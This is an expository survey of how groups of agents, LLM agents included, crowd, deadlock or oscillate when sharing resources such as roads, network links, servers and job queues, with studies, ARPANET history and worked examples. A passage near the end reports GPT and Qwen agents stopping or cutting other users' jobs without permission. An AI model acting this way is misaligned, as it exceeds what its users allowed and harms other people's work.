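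Some resources can be divided among users instead of being granted to some and refused to others. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent received a share in proportion to its bid and paid what it had bid. Agents prompted to maximize their immediate payoff converged to the Nash equilibrium. At that equilibrium, two agents that each value the whole resource at 2 bid 0.5 each and earn 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. Agents came close to this outcome when the prompt explained the advantage of low bids and told them how to signal cooperation.

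Overload is impossible in this game because the shares always add up to the available capacity. Two bidders also have no tendency to overshoot, since a small change in one bid near equilibrium hardly changes the other's best reply. If N equal bidders all give their best reply to the last round at once, a small shared deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − N/2 each round, so swings would grow with more than four bidders. Yao and colleagues saw unstable bids when the prompt left out the number of rounds, but they attribute this to agents wavering between short-term and long-term play.

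When only one user can have a resource at a time, the best arrangement is often to take turns. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Coordination Gap* with two to ten Q-learning agents, which do not use a language model. The agents often scored above 0.9 on a standard measure of fairness because their total rewards were similar. But on one of the paper's new measures of turn-taking, they did 34% to 74% worse than agents that moved at random. Disorderly access of this kind is a different problem from a swing in total demand, and a record of average use would miss it.

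In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem from computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork in the same round, nobody can eat. The researchers counted a deadlock when each agent held exactly one fork, or when the agents failed to finish within 30 rounds.

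When agents acted simultaneously, they deadlocked in 25% of games with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that picked legal moves at random deadlocked in 13% of games, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Gemini agents never deadlocked when they acted one at a time. The typical simultaneous deadlock is a form of one-round crowding, except that the agents block one another by making the same move towards different forks.

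The researchers tested several remedies, only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero when the prompt told even-numbered agents to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. It also fell to zero when agents sometimes waited a round or two at random, or exchanged three rounds of messages before acting. Neither a single round of messages nor a memory of earlier rounds made much difference.

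A prompt that asked agents to consider what the others would do reduced deadlock to 5%, whereas a warning about other drivers had made crowding worse on the two roads. This may be because an agent at the table can safely hold back, at least for a round, since an unused fork blocks nobody. A driver who avoids one road has to take the other, so if everyone avoids the same road, they all crowd onto the other.

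## Simulated vehicle fleets and systems in operation

Simulations of self-driving cars come closer to real traffic than the small games researchers have given language models. In these simulations, hundreds of cars drive through the street networks of actual towns, and learning algorithms choose their routes. The cars often fail to settle into a stable pattern, but mostly for reasons other than overshooting. The best-documented overshooting in a working system comes from the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. Published records of AI agents on shared services mainly describe surges in traffic to those services.

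### Cars that learn by trial and error

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many agents learn at the same time, each adjusting its choices to increase a reward. For a car, a shorter trip usually means a higher reward. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 22 drivers and two routes. After 200 simulated days, all the human drivers used the same route. The researchers then replaced ten of them with self-driving cars, which trained for 8,000 days, or about 22 years.

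A single self-driving car quickly learned to follow the other drivers. With ten such cars, only two of the seven algorithms settled. Under the other five, the share of cars on each route kept fluctuating around one half. When everyone had started on the shorter route, the average trip rose from 53 seconds to 67–72 seconds under these five. Some algorithms failed with as few as three to five learning cars.

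The cars probably learned too little rather than overshot, since ten cars that flipped coins would also fluctuate around one half. The game also differs from a congestion game, because the travel time on each route depends on the load of both routes. Cars on the shorter route must give way to cars from the longer one, so drivers do best when they all take the same route.

In *URB*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) used the street networks of two French towns, St. Arnoult and Provins, and the German city of Ingolstadt, with 222 to 1,035 drivers. They replaced 40% of the drivers with self-driving cars and trained the cars for 6,000 days with one of four algorithms. The table shows the average trip time in minutes over a 100-day test after training, for the best of three runs.

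| Drivers | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the self-driving cars | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Self-driving cars, best learning algorithm | 3.12 | 2.92 | 4.55 |
| Self-driving cars, always on the route that is fastest when empty | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Self-driving cars, random routes | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

A fixed rule that ignores traffic beat every learning algorithm in all three places, so crowding was probably not the learners' main difficulty. The remaining human drivers' trips became about 3% longer in St. Arnoult and less than 2% longer in Provins, and hardly changed in Ingolstadt.

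One of the four algorithms, QMIX, produced sudden jumps in travel time. QMIX trains all the cars towards a common goal through a shared neural network that combines their individual estimates. Akman and colleagues connect the jumps to earlier findings that all agents can change their preferences at once when this network's weights shift. This would be simultaneous revision triggered by a software update rather than by the previous day's traffic.

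A later study, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026), had more success with a different algorithm and 10,000 simulated days of training. It replaced 40% of the drivers in Ingolstadt with self-driving cars. The cars' trips were 3.7% shorter than those of the drivers they replaced, but the remaining drivers' trips became 1.7% longer.

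The researchers then trained each self-driving car to take some account of the delay it caused others. They reran every training day without the car, measured how much time the other drivers saved, and added a tenth of that time to the penalty the car was learning to reduce. The human drivers' loss fell to 1.1%, and the self-driving cars did about as well as before. Doubling the weight on others' delay helped the human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points and left the self-driving cars 1.3 points worse off.

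An owner might still prefer a selfish car. When only the 10% of self-driving cars with the most influence on traffic had the social reward, their trips became 0.2% longer than before the change, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.2% shorter.

These simulations are not a good test of day-to-day oscillation. Human drivers stop learning when the self-driving cars arrive, and the cars stop learning before the final test. Each car also has information about the cars that left earlier that day, so they don't all choose at once. Oscillation could still occur during training. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists it as a possible result of many agents learning together.

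### A fleet with one controller

A company could also choose all its cars' routes centrally. In *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 1,000 drivers and two routes. Each day, the controller divided its cars between the routes to suit its goal, using the exact number of human drivers who would take each route.

When the controller minimized its fleet's total travel time, traffic settled. A small fleet saved time at the expense of human drivers, but once the fleet made up more than about a quarter of all cars, human drivers saved time too. Traffic oscillated only when a large fleet tried to slow human drivers down. The human drivers learned from their own trips and gave the latest one a weight of 20%, so the controller could always react faster than they did.

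The controller thus kept traffic away from equilibrium on purpose. This might even benefit the operator, because when drivers could choose whether to join the fleet, the strategies that harmed human drivers gave the operator the largest market share.

### The cost of the learning period

A fleet that eventually settles may still delay other drivers for years. Akman and colleagues measured the delay as the average extra travel time per driver during training, compared with the 50 days before the self-driving cars arrived. Human drivers in Ingolstadt lost 0.67 to 1.22 minutes a day, depending on the algorithm, on trips that had taken about 4.2 minutes.

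These figures need caution because the paper's measure of training cost seems to include something besides learning. Cars that choose at random have nothing to learn, but the paper lists a training cost of 0.99 minutes per driver for them in Ingolstadt. In the test, they lengthened the average trip by only 0.24 minutes.

The harm also occurs only if the cars learn on public roads, and a company could instead train them in a simulator before deploying them. Psarou and colleagues argued in 2025 that no simulator predicted human route choice well enough for this. They also found that when human drivers reacted to the self-driving cars, the two algorithms that had settled could lead everyone to the slower of the two equilibria.

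Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, compare learners with the best possible outcome. They define the price of learning at time t as

PoL(t) = C(πₜ) / C(a*)

where C(πₜ) is the expected total cost of the agents' current choices and C(a*) is the lowest possible total cost. Unlike the price of anarchy, this ratio can be well above 1 even when every equilibrium is optimal.

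They applied this to a simplified Amsterdam metro, with 100 passengers travelling to the central station from the west and 100 from the east. The passengers were Q-learning agents that tried random routes less and less often. They compared the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, with that line, and in a possible future version with another connection. In all three networks, the equilibrium is also the optimum.

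When all passengers had the same learning rate, the price of learning started well above 1 and eventually fell to 1. In the oldest network, western passengers had only one route, while eastern passengers chose between a direct route and a detour. Trying the detour, rather than overshooting, probably caused much of the early loss. After the North–South line opened, total cost was close to the optimum, but the difference in travel time between western and eastern passengers kept oscillating, which a measure of total cost alone would not show.

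The loss lasted longer when the two groups learned at different rates. When one group learned five times as fast as the other, the price of learning stayed well above 1 for thousands of rounds. In the future network, it sometimes never fell to 1, and the faster learners often kept an advantage.

### The ARPANET's swinging routes

The ARPANET sent data in small packets through a network of switching computers, or nodes. From May 1979, each node measured the delay on its outgoing links, averaged it over ten seconds and reported significant changes to all the other nodes. Every node then recalculated the fastest route to every destination. Because the nodes ran the same program on the same reports, they reacted at nearly the same time.

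*The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) explains the result with two regions joined by two identical links, A and B. If most of the traffic is on A, the nodes receive reports that A is slow, and they all move their traffic to B. The next reports show that B is slow and A is fast, so all the traffic moves back. This continues until traffic falls. At any time, about half the capacity between the regions is idle while the other half is overloaded.

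Khanna and Zinky, who worked at the network company BBN, identified three causes:

- The reported delays varied too widely. A busy link could look 20 times as slow as an idle link of the same speed, so one report could drive away all its traffic.
- Nothing limited how much a link's reported delay could change from one report to the next.
- All nodes changed their routes at once, because their software gave new reports high priority.

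The swings occurred only under heavy load. In light traffic, most of the delay came from sending the signal itself, and that delay did not depend on other nodes' route choices. As traffic grew, queues made up more of the delay, and the same program became unstable. This agrees with the two-road theory, in which adding users destabilizes a fixed learning rule.

Staggering the nodes' updates would have been an obvious remedy, but the ARPANET's design made it difficult. Each packet carried only its destination, and every node along the route chose the next link. If some nodes used new reports while others used old ones, they could send packets around in loops. Staggering the updates would have required major changes to the packets and the forwarding system.

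In July 1987, the engineers therefore changed only the costs that the nodes reported. On a standard link, the new cost ranged from 30 to 90 units, so a full link cost at most as much as three idle ones. The cost started to rise only when the link was more than half full. Each new measurement counted equally with the average of earlier ones, and the cost could change by only slightly more than 15 units per report, so it took about four reports to go from the lowest cost to the highest. A new link started at the highest cost, so traffic moved to it gradually.

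Under the old rule, a typical link carrying 75% of its capacity would report a cost four times that of the other links and lose more than 90% of its traffic. Under the new rule, it would report twice the others' cost and lose less than 30%. The load could still oscillate, but within limits. In exchange, some packets no longer took the fastest route, because the engineers wanted a good route for the average packet instead of the best route for each one.

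| Peak hours | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Average number of links on the route taken | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Average number of links on the shortest route | 3.97 | 3.24 |

Delay fell by 47% although traffic rose by 13%. The number of packets lost to congestion also dropped sharply. Part of the improvement came from the traffic itself, since messages in August had shorter distances to travel. But the routes also improved, from 24% longer than the shortest ones to 14% longer.

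This is strong practical evidence that the engineers had found a real problem, but it compares two months without a control group. The two links are an illustration, and Khanna and Zinky do not report round-by-round loads for an actual pair of links, so the size of the real swings is unknown.

### Navigation apps

Navigation apps also use recent traffic to advise many drivers at once. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) describes how, in 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, and residents could not get out of their driveways. The apps moved congestion from the highways to the town, but the account does not show traffic swinging back and forth between them.

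Google's researchers reported more favourable results in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), a simulation of Salt Lake City. On average, users of the app saved 6.5% of their travel time, and those it sent on a different route saved 12.5%. Because these figures are averages, they don't show whether the traffic on each road was steady.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a later experiment on real traffic, in which Google changed its route recommendations in ten US cities over six months. The researchers chose about 100 often-congested road segments in each city, and on alternate days the app preferred similar routes that avoided them. This changed the recommendations for fewer than 2% of the trips observed.

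Typical speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments. Across all affected roads, including those that received the extra traffic, they rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at peak times, so the improvement on the chosen segments outweighed any slowdown elsewhere.

The experiment shows that a central operator can spread traffic out by diverting only a few drivers. It does not show how the app behaves when it reacts freely to congestion, because the researchers chose the segments in advance from historical data. The two-day schedule would also make a natural two-day swing hard to recognize, since both would change traffic every day.

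### AI agents on shared services

GitHub, a service where programmers store and test code, receives a lot of traffic from AI agents. In its availability report for May 2026, GitHub attributed its rapid traffic growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic software development. It had nine incidents that month. ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* quotes a GitHub representative listing automation and the use of programming interfaces among the fastest-growing loads.

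Growth of this kind can overload a service without any oscillation. If demand rises every month and capacity does not keep up, the service will eventually fail even if no agent reacts to congestion.

Individual incidents also look like surges. GitHub's report for December 2025 describes a severe spike in traffic, mainly to its search functions. The company found the source and improved its request limits. Its report for June 2026 describes an incident in which error rates returned to normal after engineers blocked an unusual pattern of traffic. Neither account describes users moving to another resource and then returning when that one became crowded.

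GitHub's report for August 2026 gives an example of central control. The company moved 33% of the jobs on an overloaded group of servers to spare capacity, which reduced peak processor use in the servers' cache from 98% to 80%. GitHub could decide how many jobs to move, whereas too many might have moved at once if each job had been routed independently.

Some outages of AI services are unrelated to load. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, failed for 46 minutes in January 2026 because of a configuration error during a model update, according to GitHub's report for that month.

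A search limited to GitHub found no incident records from 2025 or 2026 that showed deployed AI agents swinging between resources from round to round. This is weak evidence that such swings do not occur, because the search covered only one site and companies rarely publish data detailed enough to reveal them.

### Retries can look like adaptation

A service's load can also rise and fall regularly because programs retry failed requests at the same time. Suppose a brief fault disconnects 300 agents from a server that can accept 100 requests per second. If they all try again after exactly one second, 300 requests arrive together and most fail. If the rejected agents wait two seconds and then four, they still return together. Engineers call this a retry storm when the retries keep the server overloaded.

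The usual remedy is randomised back-off, where each program waits a random time before retrying. If the 300 agents spread their retries evenly over ten seconds, only about 30 requests arrive per second. A longer wait does not help if it is the same for everyone. Rate limits that reset for all agents at once can cause the same problem.

A fixed timer is enough to synchronize agents in a retry storm, even if they learn nothing and never compare two options. A regular pattern in a server's load therefore does not prove day-to-day adjustment.

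### What logs would reveal oscillation

To detect oscillation among AI agents, an operator would need to record the load on every server each time the agents choose. If the agents choose every ten seconds and alternate between two servers, each server has three busy rounds and three quiet ones every minute, so its average load per minute looks steady.

Separate records for each server would help distinguish switching from retries. When agents switch between servers, the load on one rises as the load on the other falls, whereas retries on a timer can make each server's load rise and fall without an opposite change elsewhere. The logs would also need to mark retries and include the load report each agent saw before choosing. The operator could then estimate the response function and check whether its slope at equilibrium is below −1.

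The operator could then test the cause by hiding the load report from all agents during some hours and showing it during others, as Ezaki and colleagues did with simulated servers. Hiding it from only half of the agents would be less informative, because both halves would share congestion. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) found that switching all traffic between two treatments gave accurate estimates on congested internet links. If the swings stopped whenever the report was hidden, the agents' reaction to it would be the likely cause. If they continued, the operator would have to rule out timers and the agents' reactions to their own rejected requests.

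## Where the congestion model fits AI deployments and where it fails

The two-road model describes many independent users who learn from past costs, choose at the same moment and compete for fixed capacity. AI deployments depart from these assumptions in several ways. Some steady the load, some enlarge its swings, and others replace the swings with a different problem.

| Assumption in the model | Common departure in AI deployments | Effect on instability |
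|---|---|---|
| Agents learn between rounds | A fixed model rereads a prompt | Chaos is less likely, but a bad pattern can last |
| Agents react to past costs | Agents anticipate one another | A little steadies the load; a lot causes persistent concentration |
| Many small, independent users | Copies of one model | More likely |
| Many small, independent users | One operator places many jobs | Less likely |
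| Everyone chooses at once | Requests arrive at different times | Less likely, unless load reports are old |
| Capacity is fixed | Capacity expands with demand | Less likely, unless the added capacity arrives late |
| Costs reset each round | Queues carry over | Swings waste less, but a backlog can build up |
| Free choice | Prices, quotas and admission rules | Quotas can prevent it; fast-changing prices can worsen it |
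| Use makes an option worse | Use makes an option better | Concentration replaces oscillation, and may be desirable |
| No communication | Agents exchange messages | Less likely if they can settle on different choices before acting |

### A job service with two regions

Suppose 1,000 agents each submit one job a minute to a service with two regions, East and West. Each region can process 600 jobs a minute and rejects the rest. The agents run on a fixed model and see only each region's requests from the previous minute, as a percentage of its capacity. If the two figures are equal, the agents split evenly. For each percentage point that East was busier than West, an agent's odds of choosing East fall by about 2.4%.

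If x is the share of agents that chose East and C is the capacity of each region, the response function is

x′ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x − ½))), with k = 4,800/C

With C = 600, k is 8. The slope at an even split is −k/4 = −2, so a small gap doubles and changes sides every minute.

The operator could stagger the choices by showing the report to a random quarter of the agents each minute, while the others stay in their current regions. The slope then becomes 0.25 by the formula for partial revision, and the gap shrinks.

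| Minute | Requests to East, everyone chooses | Requests to East, a random quarter chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 520 |
| 1 | 460 | 505 |
| 2 | 579 | 501 |
| 3 | 347 | 500 |
| 4 | 773 | 500 |
| 5 | 101 | 500 |
| 6 | 960 | 500 |

When all the agents choose at once, the split ends up alternating between 979:21 and 21:979. The service then rejects 379 jobs every minute, although it has room for 1,200 and each region receives an average of 500. Staggering the choices prevents this as long as fewer than two thirds of the agents choose in the same minute and the reports are fairly fresh. Even with only a quarter choosing each minute, small gaps would grow again if the report reached the agents four minutes later.

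Instead of staggering, the operator could add capacity. This reduces the difference that the agents see in the report, so they react less.

| Capacity of each region | Long-run split | Rejected jobs per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 979:21, alternating | 379 |
| 800 | 929:71, alternating | 129 |
| 900 | 888:112, alternating | 0 |
| 1,000 | 830:170, alternating | 0 |
| More than 1,200 | 500:500 | 0 |

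If jobs were split evenly, each region would need room for only 500 a minute. Each needs room for almost 900 to avoid rejecting jobs during the swing, and more than 1,200 to stop the swing. Extra capacity would not stop it if the agents reacted only to which region was busier, as in the constant-share rule.

Cloud services often add capacity automatically when demand rises. This can keep growth in total demand from destabilizing the service, but capacity that follows the load from region to region can arrive too late. Suppose the operator divided the 1,200 places each minute in proportion to the previous minute's requests. Even if the swing stayed at 979:21, the 979 jobs would reach a region with room for about 25, and the service would complete 46 jobs a minute instead of 621.

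### Fixed models and anticipation

Most deployed agents run on models that do not learn between rounds. If such agents see only the last load and choose an option less often the busier it was, the load cannot become chaotic. Applying their response function twice gives an increasing map, so the loads in every second round move in one direction until they level off. The load therefore either settles at one value or ends up alternating between two. This argument does not cover agents whose prompts contain several rounds of history.

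A fixed model also has no learning process to correct a bad choice it keeps making. In the two-road experiment, the warned agents stayed on the crowded road for 100 rounds. A learner would have become more likely to leave as its slow trips added up.

Those agents apparently stayed because they expected others to switch, which the basic model does not allow for. In the job service, suppose a fraction h of the agents expects the crowd to leave the busy region and therefore goes there. If they respond as strongly as the others but in the opposite direction, the slope at an even split becomes

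−2(1 − 2h)

Small gaps die out if h is between one quarter and three quarters. If fewer agents anticipate, the load oscillates. If more do, the slope is above 1, so a gap grows in the same direction each minute and most agents end up in one region.

### Copies, small users and large operators

Copies of one model fit the assumption of identical users better than people do. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and a group of people open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded some of them for giving a different answer from another participant. Even with this reward, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people.

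Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies, but still more often than people. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, also helped but didn't close the gap with people. Telling models that they faced an identical copy made little difference on average. They did better when the researchers told them to list many valid answers and pick one at random.

This was a one-off naming task with many possible answers, so it provides little evidence about swings over time. Mixing different models would not guarantee stability. If agents respond only to the last report, the slope of the population's response is the average of the individual slopes, so adding a second model helps only if it responds more weakly than the first or in the opposite direction.

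An operator that places many jobs has a reason to spread them out, because its own jobs delay one another. If it placed all 1,000, it could send 500 to each region. Even an operator with 100 jobs could keep the service balanced by predicting how the other 900 agents would split and sending its own jobs to the emptier region. This works if the previous split was no more uneven than about 528:472. Beyond that, 100 jobs are too few to offset the other agents' reaction.

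### Staggered requests and old reports

Requests to a real service usually arrive at different times, so later agents may be able to see what earlier ones did. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining philosophers experiment, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never deadlocked when the agents acted one at a time, but Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of these games and Grok 4.1 in 25%. The Claude agents chose to wait in about 36% of their actions, compared with 11% for Gemini, and often ran out of time. Taking turns prevents simultaneous grabs but does not help agents that wait too often.

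Staggered requests can still cause oscillation if the agents rely on old reports. Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, modeled customers who arrive continuously and choose between two queues. Each extra person in the reported queue divides the odds of joining it by about 2.7. If λ customers arrive per unit of time and each customer in a queue finishes at rate μ, the queues start to oscillate when the report is older than

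Δ = 2 arccos(−2μ/λ) / √(λ² − 4μ²)

This limit on the report's age applies only when the arrival rate, λ, is more than twice the service rate, μ. At lower arrival rates, the queues settle however old the report is. If jobs take ten minutes on average and arrive once a minute, the limit is about 3.6 minutes. Busier services need fresher reports because more customers join the wrong queue before its length is updated.

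Pender and colleagues give a real example of delayed information, a hospital website that showed the emergency room waiting time from 20 minutes earlier. They found that publishing a moving average can also cause oscillation. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) proposes reporting how fast each queue is growing as well as its length. With the right weight on the growth rate, the delay can be longer before the queues start to oscillate.

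### Queues that carry over

In the two-road model, congestion doesn't carry over from one day to the next. A job service may instead queue unprocessed jobs, which changes the harm that instability causes. Suppose each region in the example keeps its excess jobs for the next minute, and the report includes them. The region that most agents have just left then still looks fairly busy, so fewer agents return at once. The swing shrinks from 979:21 to about 866:134. Each region clears its backlog in its quiet minute, so the service completes every job, but 266 of them wait an extra minute.

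Persistent concentration is much worse when queues carry over. If 960 agents kept choosing East, its queue would grow by 360 jobs every minute, and the delay would grow without limit. Alternation would delay some jobs by a minute. On the two roads, by contrast, concentration and alternation led to the same average delay.

*Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) calculates how much capacity keeps queues bounded when their owners learn independently. The queues compete to send packets to servers and resend any that fail. The queues stay bounded if the servers give priority to older packets and have enough capacity that a central scheduler could handle twice the arrival rate.

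In *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*, Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025) removed the priority rule but let each server store one packet. They proved that total capacity of more than three times the arrival rate is enough, provided each queue receives packets in less than half of the time steps. A general guarantee needs at least twice the arrival rate, and the exact requirement between two and three times is unknown.

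Both results assume that each queue does nearly as well over time as it would have by always using the best single server. The language-model agents that stayed on the crowded road failed this condition by a wide margin, so these guarantees would not apply to a service with such agents.

### Prices, quotas and admission rules

An admission rule can prevent overload without changing the agents' behavior. If East received 979 requests and forwarded the 379 it could not process, West would have 400 in total and the service would complete all 1,000 jobs. The forwarding has to be automatic because rejected agents that choose again can all make the same choice, as the two-server experiment showed.

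A price that follows the load too closely can make the swing worse. If the service adds a surcharge based on the previous minute's requests, and the agents respond to it as strongly as to the load report, k doubles to 16. A price that adjusts before the agents commit their jobs, as in an auction for places, avoids the problem because the agents don't have to act on the previous minute's price.

Waiting can also work like a price, because a longer wait makes an option less attractive. *Selfish Behavior and Resource Competition in Multi-Agent Systems* (Courcoubetis and Dimakis, 2025) studies a large population of agents that repeatedly queue for resources, such as taxi drivers waiting for passengers. Each agent follows a policy, a fixed rule for what to do in each situation, and gradually switches to policies that earn more per hour.

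They found a potential function that cannot fall as agents move to better policies, so it works much like Rosenthal's potential. It guarantees that a population starting near equilibrium stays near it under many learning rules. Under replicator dynamics, in which policies with above-average rewards gain users, the population converges to equilibrium if the necessary policies are in use from the start.

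Courcoubetis and Dimakis also considered proportional fairness. An allocation is proportionally fair if, under a switch to any other allocation, the agents' percentage gains would add up to no more than their percentage losses. In their model, rewards have this property when agents spend all their time waiting for resources and none using them. The equilibrium to which the population converges is then as good as any outcome a central coordinator could achieve, but the stability results do not depend on proportional fairness.

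These results hold in continuous time, which Courcoubetis and Dimakis chose partly to avoid the instability that Chotibut and colleagues found, so a fair allocation rule might not stop 1,000 agents from overshooting in the same minute. Waiting times may also fail to settle when they adjust as gradually as the agents' choices. In a simulation based on New York taxi data, drivers converged on the best policies, but waiting times across the 64 regions kept oscillating for a long time. Courcoubetis and Dimakis attribute this to multiple equilibria.

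### Resources that gain value with use

Some shared resources improve as more agents use them. A common data format is more useful when other agents can read it, and a shared store of past results saves more work as it grows. Agents then have a reason to choose the more popular option, so a small lead tends to grow. Everyone may end up using the same option, and none of them could gain by switching alone, whereas agents crowded onto one road could.

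Similarity between agents helps when they benefit from making the same choice, such as using a common format. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded matching answers, copies of a model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. But agents may settle on an inferior format and stay with it because none gains by switching alone. Many resources benefit from additional use at first and become congested later. For example, a server that stores earlier results may get faster with use until it runs out of processing capacity, and the congestion model applies only beyond that point.

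### Communication, and one agent for everyone

Agents that can communicate may be able to agree beforehand to make different choices. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's test, the Gemini agents that avoided deadlock by exchanging three rounds of messages did what they had announced 76% of the time. They completed about four times as many meals per time step as with one round of messages, but needed four to five times as many model calls per game.

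Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested communication in settings closer to office work. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. The study used five models and 77 scenarios, with 20 runs of most scenarios for each arrangement. The settings were:

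- a computing budget shared by 4 to 16 researchers, too small for all their jobs
- a queue of software changes that four users wanted to merge before a release
- a fully booked clinic, where each urgent appointment displaced a routine one
- a group food order, restaurant reservation or trip for 4 to 16 people

The table shows average results for two Claude models. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row gives the percentage of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

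| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team with messages | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, coordinators fulfilled one user's specific request about twice as often as teams with messages did. Messages helped greatly with the computing budget, where silent teams achieved 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, silent Opus 5 teams did better than those with messages.

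The failures look different from a crowd rushing between options. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or reduced other users' jobs without permission. In the group orders, agents often completed a purchase before a relevant message reached them. The researchers reran failed orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the reruns fulfilled the request, compared with 46% without the rule.

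Separate agents can also do better than a coordinator when given suitable instructions. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents to insist on same-day appointments, use information from other callers and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, above both coordinators. However, the coordinators did not receive these instructions.

Each run was a single episode, so agents could not react to the previous day's crowding and the study does not test for day-to-day oscillation. It also does not isolate the effect of having separate users, because the coordinator received every request in one place and part of its advantage came from having more information.

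### A practical test

An operator can check for overshooting before deployment by measuring the response function near balance. For the job service, this means showing the agents reports based on splits of 55:45 and 45:55 and recording how many choose East. About 40% would do so after 55:45 and 60% after 45:55, which gives a slope of

(0.40 − 0.60) / (0.55 − 0.45) = −2

A slope below −1 predicts oscillation, and a slope above 1 predicts persistent concentration. If the slope is between −1 and 1, small gaps shrink over time. With 1,000 independent choices after each report, the standard error of the slope is about 0.22. If the regions differ, the operator should test splits on either side of the equilibrium split rather than on either side of 50:50.

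Repeating the test with splits closer to balance, such as 51:49 and 49:51, helps show whether agents react to how much busier a region is or only to which one is busier. If 96% of agents always choose the emptier region, the measured slope goes from about −9 to −46. A change that steep means the agents react only to which region is busier, so adding capacity will not steady them.

Agents may respond differently after a few rounds of their own experience, so the operator also needs a trial in which the agents' choices determine the next report. One run should start near balance and another with most agents in one region, because some populations recover from small disturbances but not from large ones.

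The operator should record the load every round during this trial. In the unstable job service, each region averages 500 requests a minute, the same as with an even split. But the standard deviation is 479 requests, compared with 16 if agents chose independently by coin flip.

Persistent concentration shows up in the average load of each region, but average cost can hide a change in the agents' behavior. For two identical options with linear costs, Ezaki and colleagues show that the extra cost is proportional to

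(average f − ½)² + variance of f

where f is the share of agents choosing the previously emptier option in each round. The first term measures a lasting tendency to follow or avoid that option, and the second measures how much the response varies from round to round. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the traffic warning added 12.5 minutes through the first term and removed 9.8 through the second, so average travel time alone hid most of the change.

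The operator should repeat the test whenever the model or the wording of the report changes.
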